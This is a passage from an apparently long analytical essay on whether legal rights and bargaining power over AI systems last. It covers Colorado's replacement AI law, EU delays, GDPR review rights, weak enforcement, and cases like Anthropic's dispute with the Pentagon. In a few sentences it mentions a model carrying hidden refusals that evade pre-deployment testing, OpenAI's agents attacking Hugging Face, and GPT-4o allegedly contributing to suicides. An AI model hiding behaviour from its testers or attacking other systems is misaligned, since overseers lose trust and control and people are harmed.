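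Colorado's replacement for its AI Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that x.AI's lawsuit could delay it. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) identifies the main loss as the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats particular groups. Companies also no longer have to assess a system's impact, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

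People affected by a decision keep some rights under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. A company must tell them that it uses automated technology in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or public benefits. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain what part the technology played. They can then ask the company to correct wrong data and provide "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, look at the primary evidence and not simply defer to the system's output.

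However, the company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 Act had required it where technically feasible. The new wording lets a company argue that review costs too much, and that argument is likely to be strongest where a system makes the most decisions. For example, a lender that rejects 50,000 people a month could more plausibly claim that it can't afford review than one that rejects 50.

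The new law also exempts many activities. Most healthcare providers and insurers have lighter duties under it, because other rules already cover them. Fraud prevention that state or federal law requires doesn't count as a "consequential decision". The law would cover a benefits office that uses software to decide who is eligible, but it might not cover one that uses software to choose which claims to investigate for fraud.

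The law accounts in one way for systems that change after launch. A developer must tell the companies that use its system about any update likely to affect the system's results in a relevant way, and must keep version records for at least three years. A reviewer who has learned where a system goes wrong would at least find out that it had changed.

### Layering in the EU

The EU's amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mostly changed dates and added exceptions. It left the structure of the AI Act in place, so it is closer to layering than to displacement. The duties for high-risk systems, including designing for human oversight, were due to apply to uses such as hiring, education and policing from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices, they postponed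 it from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

A delay can have permanent effects because the AI Act largely exempts older systems. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk requirements. It loses the exemption only if it significantly changes the design. A company that launches a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027 could still be selling it to new employers in 2032 without complying, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would have to comply from the start. The postponement gave companies 16 more months to launch exempt systems.

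The exemption has limits. Providers and deployers of older systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and the Act's bans apply to old and new systems alike. Commercial AI products also change often, so many will probably lose the exemption through redesign. But the exemption gives providers a reason to describe a redesign as minor, or to put off an improvement that would trigger the full duties.

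Other changes were smaller. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators also moved most of the requirements for AI in machinery to separate product rules, which the Commission has to write in time for August 2028.

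Companies that wanted fewer duties didn't get everything they wanted from the negotiations. A provider may judge that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, for example because it performs only a narrow task. The Commission proposed that such providers no longer have to register their systems in a public database. According to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the member states rejected this proposal and agreed only to a simpler form. Journalists and campaigners will therefore still be able to see which companies have exempted themselves.

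### Drift in the right to human review

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly accepted. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

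The right in Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its coverage can shrink without any change to its text. When an organisation buys a tool that scores applicants and has an employee confirm each score, it can argue that a human made the decision. As more organisations work this way, Article 22 covers a smaller share of the decisions that software effectively makes.

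In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 of the GDPR somewhat harder to avoid. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Having a bank employee sign off on the decision therefore doesn't necessarily exempt it from Article 22. Applicants still have to show how much the lender relied on the score, which is difficult when the lender holds the records.

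The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its article on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the general rule against making significant decisions by automated means alone. Organisations may now generally do so if they provide safeguards. These include information about the decision and the chance to obtain human intervention, so a rejected applicant can still ask for a person to review the decision. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

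In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The AI Omnibus of July 2026 amended three other regulations but did not change the GDPR.

### Conversion and the federal challenge to state laws

Congress first tried to override state AI laws openly. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision.

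President Trump then turned to existing laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that make developers alter "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The order would use that ban, a consumer protection rule, against state laws meant to protect consumers from discrimination, much as companies once used antitrust law to hinder unions.

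This is far from certain to work, because a president can't repeal a state law and judges decide whether federal law overrides it. But the threat may have influenced legislators before any judge ruled on it. Goodwin lists the administration's efforts among the concerns that led Colorado to form a bipartisan committee on its AI Act. The committee recommended the changes that became law.

### Why losing a vote may increase lobbying

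The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, offer an explanation for why new rights attract such determined opposition. They distinguish de jure power, which political institutions assign, from de facto power, which comes from other sources. These correspond roughly to formal and effective power. An earlier version, *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, describes a society of landowners and workers in which the main economic question is whether workers can sell their labour freely or are forced to work on the landowners' terms. The argument runs as follows:

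1. A country becomes democratic, and workers gain formal power because they have more votes.
2. Landowners now stand to lose more from ordinary politics, so effective power becomes more valuable to them.
3. They spend more on lobbying, or even on paramilitary forces.
4. This spending offsets part or all of the formal power they lost.

If the offset is complete, the country has a "captured democracy", which keeps its elections but chooses economic rules that favour the landowners.

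Applied to AI, the model predicts that companies will lobby harder after a legislature passes an oversight law than before. Colorado's experience is consistent with this. In the two years after the governor signed the Act, industry critics attacked it, legislators postponed it, x.AI sued and the legislature replaced it. This is weak evidence for the model, because the same events could have followed if the Act was badly drafted and legislators came to agree with its critics. The model also doesn't imply that the offset is always complete. Comparing lobbying spending before and after the vote would be a better test.

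A related idea is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971. Capture can happen without bribery. Each company has a large stake in the regulator's decisions, while each member of the public has a small one, so officials hear mostly from companies. Officials may also rely on companies for technical knowledge and later for jobs.

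Industry could capture the process that sets the EU's technical standards for AI. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the AI Act, so the standards determine much of what human oversight will require in practice. Expert committees at European standards bodies write them, and companies can more easily pay people to attend for years than consumer groups can. The standards were late, and legislators cited this as a reason to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems. An industry that benefits from a delay shouldn't have much influence over how long it lasts, even though these events don't show that companies slowed the work down.

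Regulatory capture is easier to allege than to prove, because a captured regulator may make the same decision as one persuaded by evidence. One sign of capture would be that a regulator changes its position after meeting companies but not after receiving equally good evidence from their critics.

### The case for changing the rules

Supporters of the Omnibus argue that the original timetable had become unworkable. The European Parliament and Council note that the standards were late and that many member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the AI Act relies on. Companies therefore faced higher costs than expected. According to Cooley, both industry and member states raised concerns, because a company would have had to show compliance before the standards were finished. It might have paid for one testing procedure in 2026 and then had to replace it in 2027.

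The legislators maintain that the changes don't lower the level of protection. They also expect unclear rules to hurt smaller companies most, since a large company can pay lawyers to resolve uncertainty, while a company of twenty people may leave the market.

Critics of Colorado's 2024 Act had similar concerns. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) lists the Act's broad scope, its potential burden on local businesses that adopt AI, and uncertainty about how to comply. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports broad bipartisan support for the replacement, whose lead Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, also sponsored the 2024 Act. This counts against the view that opponents of regulation simply overpowered its supporters, although a sponsor may accept a weaker law to avoid having none.

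Missing standards are a strong reason to postpone duties that depend on measurement, such as accuracy or resistance to attack, but a weaker reason to postpone simpler ones. An employer doesn't need a European standard to tell its workers that it is using a high-risk system or to give a reviewer the authority to reject a result. The legislators postponed both kinds of duty, although they could have kept the original date for the simpler ones.

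Repeated delay also weakens the next deadline. A company that spent money to be ready for August 2026 has now paid more than a competitor that waited, which gives both less reason to prepare early for the 2027 deadline. The legislators seem aware of the problem, since they call on the Commission to have guidance and standards ready in time "to avoid further delays", but they do so in the regulation's explanatory recitals, which don't bind the Commission.

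### Rights in force that few people enforce

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor check it each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, to publish a summary of the audit, and to notify candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

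The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer first judges for itself whether its tool does so. An outsider can't distinguish an employer with no tool from one that has a tool and publishes nothing. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

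The New York State Comptroller audited the city department that enforces the law and published the results in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's information line to complain about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

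Few applicants complain because those who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain, and employers fail to publish the notice that should tell them. Enforcement based on complaints therefore works worst where companies disclose least. The city could improve enforcement without new legislation by inspecting employers at random and asking each one to declare whether it uses a screening tool.

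Police in New Orleans didn't follow the city's rules on face recognition. A 2022 ordinance allowed them to use it to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, with trained examiners at a state centre checking possible matches. It also required the police to report to the city council. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that since early 2023 officers had also been receiving live alerts on their phones from a private network of more than 200 cameras. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, which the police left out of their reports to the council.

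The council had formal power over face recognition, but it depended on the police for information about its use. A private non-profit ran the cameras, so the council had no contract or purchase to inspect. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, after an officer raised concerns and while the newspaper was investigating. Council members then proposed allowing live use under certain conditions. If a council legalises a practice after discovering it, the police have in effect changed the rule by breaking it, though the council also gets a chance to set limits that it can check.

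Colorado's new law may have similar problems. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and it creates no new right to sue, though people can still sue under existing discrimination law. The Colorado General Assembly provided $46,190 for the work in fiscal year 2026–27, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law will apply for only half of that year, so the budget may grow. But someone working two days a week would struggle to supervise all the state's employers, banks, landlords and schools.

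Until 2030, the attorney general must usually also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking it to court, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. This is reasonable for a small business that misunderstood its duties, but it also lets a company wait for its first warning before complying, at little risk. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many warnings companies have ignored. These reports will give outsiders better evidence than was available in New York before the Comptroller's audit.

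### How separate risks add up

An oversight right has to survive in several ways at once. In an invented example, a state gives residents the right to an independent audit of any scoring system that affects their benefits. In any year, the statute has a 0.95 chance of surviving, the funding for audits a 0.9 chance and effective enforcement a 0.9 chance. The chance that all three last a year is

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77

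and the chance that they last five years is 0.77 to the fifth power, or about 0.27. The statute alone has a chance of about 0.77 of lasting five years. An observer who checked only the statute book would therefore expect the right to survive in about three states out of four, when it would still work in about one out of four.

The multiplication is correct only if the three risks are independent, so that enforcement is no more likely to stop in a year when the legislature cuts the funding than in any other year. But a newly elected government might, in the same year, repeal the statute, cut the budget and tell officials to stop enforcing the right. Losses would then coincide more often, so more years would pass without any. If the risks overlapped as much as possible, the right would have a 0.9 chance of lasting each year and about a 0.59 chance of lasting five years. If the losses never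 happened in the same year, those chances would be 0.75 and about 0.24.

So the result depends on politics that the three separate numbers don't capture. The example also assumes that the chances stay the same every year and that nothing is ever restored. A right may be safer after its first few years, once officials have routines and residents expect their audits. A later legislature can also restore funding that an earlier one removed, and this is easier if the statute still exists.

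### Rights that have grown

Institutions can also change in favour of oversight. Mahoney and Thelen describe the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency for discrimination at work. Congress deliberately made it weak in 1964 to get the law passed. Officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. Officials, civil rights groups and judges could strengthen the right because of the same gap between a rule and its enforcement that can weaken one.

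The Omnibus strengthened the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission was already due to gain enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. The Omnibus also made the AI Office the supervisor of most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, such as a chatbot from a company that trains its own models, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can demand access to a system and inspect a company's premises. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that disobeys an order.

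The AI Office can also make a company's promises binding. If a company under investigation offers commitments, the office can accept them and close the case, then reopen it or fine the company if it breaks them. This power doesn't help with the postponed duties, because the office has no high-risk requirements to enforce until December 2027. The office's staffing isn't secure either, because the call for enough permanent experts appears only in the nonbinding recitals.

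The Omnibus bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026. The legislators who agreed to delay the rules on hiring tools acted quickly here, probably because the harm was obvious and few companies wanted to defend the practice in public.

American states have gone further on the most advanced models, despite the federal challenge. Since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and has barred them from punishing employees who warn about severe risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Each state's attorney general can seek penalties. Both laws mostly require disclosure and give the public no say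 over whether a company releases a model, though a developer can no longer quietly abandon a framework it has published.

The voluntary White House accord on outside evaluation imposes no legal duty or penalty, so a signatory that stopped cooperating would risk only its reputation and its relations with the government. The accord may still be useful if it gets evaluators into companies sooner than Congress could. But it is easier to abandon than California's law, because a company could stop following it on its own, while the legislature would have to repeal the law in public.

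## Bargaining power of users, workers, suppliers and governments

People without an enforceable right can still influence an AI system if its developer or deployer needs something they can withhold. Customers can cancel subscriptions, employees can resign, suppliers can refuse service and governments can take their contracts elsewhere. This bargaining power can disappear without a vote or an announcement, for instance when the developer or deployer finds a replacement.

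### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling people powerful without specifying over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, which is close to Weber's definition. He then proposed a source for it:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls as B becomes able to get it elsewhere. An alternative reduces B's dependence less if B must give up more to switch to it. Emerson left open exactly how the strength of B's desire and the availability of alternatives combine.

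An AI developer may badly need a supplier's chips while the supplier just as badly needs the developer's orders. Each then has a lot of power over the other, but neither has an advantage.

Emerson illustrates how power shifts using the example of two children who have only each other to play with and take turns choosing the game. Then a third child moves in nearby and befriends only the first. The first child now has another playmate and gradually starts to dominate the second, who has done nothing differently. Similarly, a software supplier can lose power over a hospital as soon as a competitor offers an equally good product.

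According to Emerson, the weaker side can restore the balance in four ways. A hospital that depends on one developer's diagnostic model, for example, could decide that it can manage without the model, or it could find a second supplier. It could also make the developer value the relationship more, perhaps by becoming its showcase customer. Or it could join with other hospitals, so that the developer can't replace one reluctant customer with another.

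Emerson reports two experiments in which people conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less if other groups accepted them. The experiments support both parts of his definition, but only for small groups. Case studies would be needed to show whether companies and armies behave similarly.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Complaints have more influence if the organisation believes the people complaining might leave and that losing them would hurt it.

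But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that service on Nigeria's railways stayed poor despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about quality switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain, while public money covered the lost revenue. An AI company could be in a similar position if the employees most critical of it resign and are easy to replace, because it would lose the people who knew what to object to.

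Many people affected by AI cannot avoid it. For example, if an employer uses an AI tool to rank job candidates, someone cannot apply there without being ranked by it.

### Three conditions for lasting influence

An invented example shows what Emerson's principle implies about durability. An insurer employs 100 specialists to check the output of its claims software. If they all stopped work, it would lose $10 million a year, but temporary staff could recover $6 million of that. The specialists want the right to reject any output, which would cost the insurer $3 million a year. If we assume that the loss is proportional to the share of specialists who stop, an insurer that cares only about money will give way if

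share who stop × (loss without substitutes − part that substitutes recover) > cost of the demand

The specialists need to act together. If they all stop, the insurer loses $4 million and should accept the demand, but if only 60 stop, it loses $2.4 million and should refuse.

Suppose the specialists win the right, and a year later better software lets temporary staff recover $8 million. The insurer would then lose only $2 million even if every specialist stopped work, so it could take the right back. It could also do so if it lost half its customers and needed half as much checking. The specialists' influence lasts only while the insurer needs the work, substitutes are scarce and enough specialists are willing to stop together.

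The specialists also have to be able to afford to go without wages. If they can't pay their rent after a month, the insurer can wait them out. A group that wins while conditions are favourable can ask for a contract, which may protect the gain for some time after the group's bargaining power has declined.

### ChatGPT users and GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users wanted GPT-4o back, some because they had built their work around it and others because they were attached to its warmer style and treated it as a companion. Users protested on social media and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI had a reason to resist, because it wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with one system.

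OpenAI gave way within days and restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Sam Altman promised plenty of notice if the company retired it. But in late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed it anyway.

Users succeeded in getting GPT-4o restored, but only for about six months. They had protested in August, during a major product launch, and subscribers could move to a competitor in minutes. OpenAI could also restore the model easily because it still had it. By February most users had stopped using GPT-4o, so OpenAI risked fewer cancellations by withdrawing it, although the remaining users may have cared about it more than ever. Those users had no contract that guaranteed access and no copy of the model to run themselves.

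### Screenwriters and the studios

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, asked for limits on AI in its 2023 contract negotiations. The studios rejected its proposal and instead offered annual meetings on technology. The writers went on strike on 2 May and stayed out for 148 days. The actors' union began its own strike in July, which stopped much of the remaining production.

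The resulting agreement prevented studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, and from treating AI-generated text as source material in ways that would reduce a writer's credit or pay. A writer could use AI with the studio's consent, but the studio couldn't require it. Studios had to tell writers if any material they gave them came from AI. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, and the guild reserved its right to object.

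This is a clear case of power despite resistance, because the studios had refused the demand before the strike. All three conditions held. The studios needed scripts, the software of 2023 could not write good ones, and the guild's members stopped work together.

The agreement was due to expire on 1 May 2026. American labour law generally requires an employer to maintain such terms after expiry until the two sides reach a new agreement or a genuine deadlock. But from the expiry date on, the writers' protection depended on what the guild could win in a new round of bargaining, against studios with access to much better software. One general argument is that workers will lose bargaining power as AI learns to do their jobs. Screenwriters are unusual because they negotiated over that risk while studios still needed them.

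### Letters from AI employees

Employees of AI companies are expensive to replace, which may give them considerable influence over what their employers build. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. The employees prevailed over managers who wanted the work. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that pledge, which it could do by itself because the pledge was a company policy.

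In July 2026, AI employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Dario Amodei proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI. The timing is consistent with the letter having had some influence, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in the same month as the letter, which gave executives another reason to reconsider. In Dahl's terms, there was some chance that executives would have called for a slower pace without the letter, but nobody knows how large.

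An open letter does not by itself withhold labor. The letter that OpenAI's staff signed during the board crisis of 2023 was effective because it threatened mass resignation and Microsoft had offered the signatories jobs. It would be harder for employees to influence the pace of AI development this way, because those who resign may find that every comparable employer is moving just as fast.

### Works councils in Germany

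German employees can elect a works council to represent them at their workplace. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. Courts have interpreted this to include technology that is merely capable of such monitoring, which covers a lot of workplace software.

If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the chair is neutral. The council can therefore delay a system and negotiate over what data it collects, who sees the results and whether managers may use them for discipline. The council can't veto the system outright, because the board can approve it on terms the council dislikes.

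Works councils may not call strikes. Their bargaining power comes from a law that requires employers to get their consent, so it doesn't depend on how hard the employees are to replace. Since 2021 the same law has treated outside expertise as necessary when a council has to assess AI, which makes it harder for an employer to refuse to pay for an expert.

The right has gaps. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from allowing staff to use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts and the company could not see their activity, so the court found no monitoring for the council to negotiate over. Many smaller workplaces have no council.

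Where the right applies, the terms of an agreement on such a system generally stay in force after it expires, until the two sides or the conciliation board replace them. An employer that wants to remove the limits has to negotiate again, even if it could now run the workplace with half the staff.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Some Microsoft employees had demanded for more than a year that the company end its work for the Israeli military. Microsoft had resisted. In May it announced that a review had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, and it dismissed several employees over their protests.

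After the Guardian's report, Microsoft ordered a new review, which found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September 2025 it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

Microsoft could enforce its terms because it hosted the service and could switch off the accounts. But the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's European data centre soon after the first article, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft thus withdrew its services from a military customer that wanted them, without showing that it could end the surveillance. The employees got part of what they wanted, and only after journalists had published evidence that managers couldn't easily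 dismiss.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under terms that always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (weapons that kill without a human decision). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

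At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services on the grounds that they were essential to national security.

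Anthropic refused publicly the day before the deadline. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

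#### The arguments on each side

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

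The Pentagon's main argument was that elected officials and the law should limit the armed forces, and that no supplier should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael also raised a practical concern, stating that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic had suggested officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. Writing for a think tank that supported the government in court, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

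The argument about vetoes is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated work, as Hegseth's first announcement did. The worry about sabotage also became harder to defend. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model it had delivered. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models.

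A remaining worry was that Anthropic, because it trains each new model, could in principle build in a refusal before delivery. The Pentagon tests new versions before using them, but a test might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

#### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the first law. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied partly on how the government behaved after the designation. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", and agencies later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws.

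The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon had "ample support", because Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude. The majority did not dispute Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

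The majority's reading gives the government a lot of power over other suppliers. Most AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, so many of them could fit the same description. Anthropic made this argument on 13 October, when it asked the full appeals court to reconsider (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

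The September ruling still stands, so the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, though the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed to win only once to create risks for everyone involved. Using two laws made the government's power more durable, as overlapping checks can do for oversight.

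#### What each side could withhold

Anthropic still refuses to allow the two uses, and the Pentagon still rejects those limits. On 20 November Michael called the company "definitely" a supply chain risk in a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and complained that its terms ruled out weapons development.

Anthropic could keep refusing the Pentagon's terms because it had other customers. It told the California court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers had asked about the consequences of working with it. But it kept growing, and raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that sold mostly to the military might have had to accept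 the Pentagon's terms within a week.

The Pentagon could hold out because it had other suppliers. It still depended on Anthropic to some extent, since it needed months to remove Claude, and the government's interest in Mythos suggests that it depended more on a model with no close equivalent. For general military use, though, replacing the supplier also removed the supplier's limits. Even a complete victory in court would not restore them, because Judge Lin held that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. The lawsuits can only protect Anthropic from punishment.

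Emerson's fourth remedy, a coalition, might have changed the result. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had no equally good alternative. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only as individuals, and their employers' models remained available. Competition law may also prevent rival companies from agreeing on the terms they offer customers.

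### What decided the results

| Group | What it could withhold | What limited its power | Did the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users, 2025 | Subscriptions | Most users moved to newer models | About six months |
| Screenwriters, 2023 | Scripts | The agreement expired in 2026 | For the term of the agreement; then subject to new bargaining |
| Google employees, 2018 | Their work | Google could change its own principles | The weapons pledge lasted until February 2025 |
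| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Their work, if they were willing to resign | Rival employers were in the same race | No result clearly due to the letter |
| German works councils | Consent that the law requires | The right covers only technology that can monitor staff | Yes, where the right applies |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Cloud and AI services | The unit could use another provider | Microsoft's services ended; the surveillance may not have |
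| Anthropic, 2026 | Permission for two uses | The Pentagon had other suppliers | Anthropic kept its limits but lost the Pentagon's business |

Publicity worked fastest when companies could concede without giving up much. OpenAI could restore a model it still had, and Microsoft could close some accounts while keeping the rest of its Israeli business. Neither company wanted the story to continue. But public attention fades, and the second GPT-4o protest achieved nothing. Publicity may even have backfired in the Pentagon's case, since Judge Lin found that officials punished Anthropic for its public criticism while private contract talks were still going on.

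The screenwriters had more bargaining power than Anthropic mostly because they were harder to replace. Both refused to supply something on the other side's terms. The studios had no alternative because nearly all experienced writers belonged to one union, while the Pentagon could sign with one of Anthropic's competitors the same day. Hosting a system, as Microsoft did, gives a supplier a stronger means of refusal but doesn't make the supplier harder to replace.

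Contract terms mattered most after the conflict was over. The writers' agreement protected them for nearly three years, regardless of how their bargaining power changed. ChatGPT users and Google's employees had only promises. Anthropic had a contract, but it couldn't see whether the Pentagon was complying, and the Pentagon was strong enough to demand a new one. A term is therefore most useful to a party that can detect a breach and doesn't need the other side's goodwill when the term comes up for renewal.

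These well-known conflicts are a biased sample. Companies probably ignore most complaints without anyone reporting it, and some suppliers may settle disagreements with governments privately. The cases can show how bargaining power works, but they can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

### Does pressure favour the organised?

People can gain influence through pressure if they have something to withhold and can act together. They are often not the people an AI system affects most. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. The people in greatest need may also lack the time and money to organise.

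The Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded had no bargaining power with Microsoft because they had nothing it needed. The Americans whom Anthropic's terms would have protected from surveillance took no part in the negotiations, and another supplier or a later chief executive could make a different decision for them. Organised users can also act against the interests of vulnerable ones. While some people campaigned to keep GPT-4o, families were suing OpenAI, alleging that the model had contributed to suicides.

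Powerful groups sometimes act for weaker ones. Microsoft's employees had little to gain personally from their protests, and some lost their jobs. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, see campaign groups and researchers as a "counterpower" that can speak for the wider public in decisions about AI. They add that such groups need shared methods, alliances with regulators, and secure funding to stay independent. In Emerson's terms, an alliance with a regulator gives campaigners access to something companies need, which is permission to operate.

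But people who depend on an ally's sympathy are in much the same position as people who depend on a developer's goodwill, because the ally may lose interest, run out of money or misjudge what they want. The German example suggests a better remedy. A works council in a warehouse can have as much say over monitoring software as one in a bank, even though the warehouse could replace its staff far more easily, because the law requires the employer to get the council's consent. A legislature could similarly require a benefits office to get the agreement of an elected claimants' body before changing its fraud software. This would give claimants bargaining power they could never have gained by threatening to leave, though they would still depend on the legislature to keep the law in place.

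## Whether human overseers can still do the job

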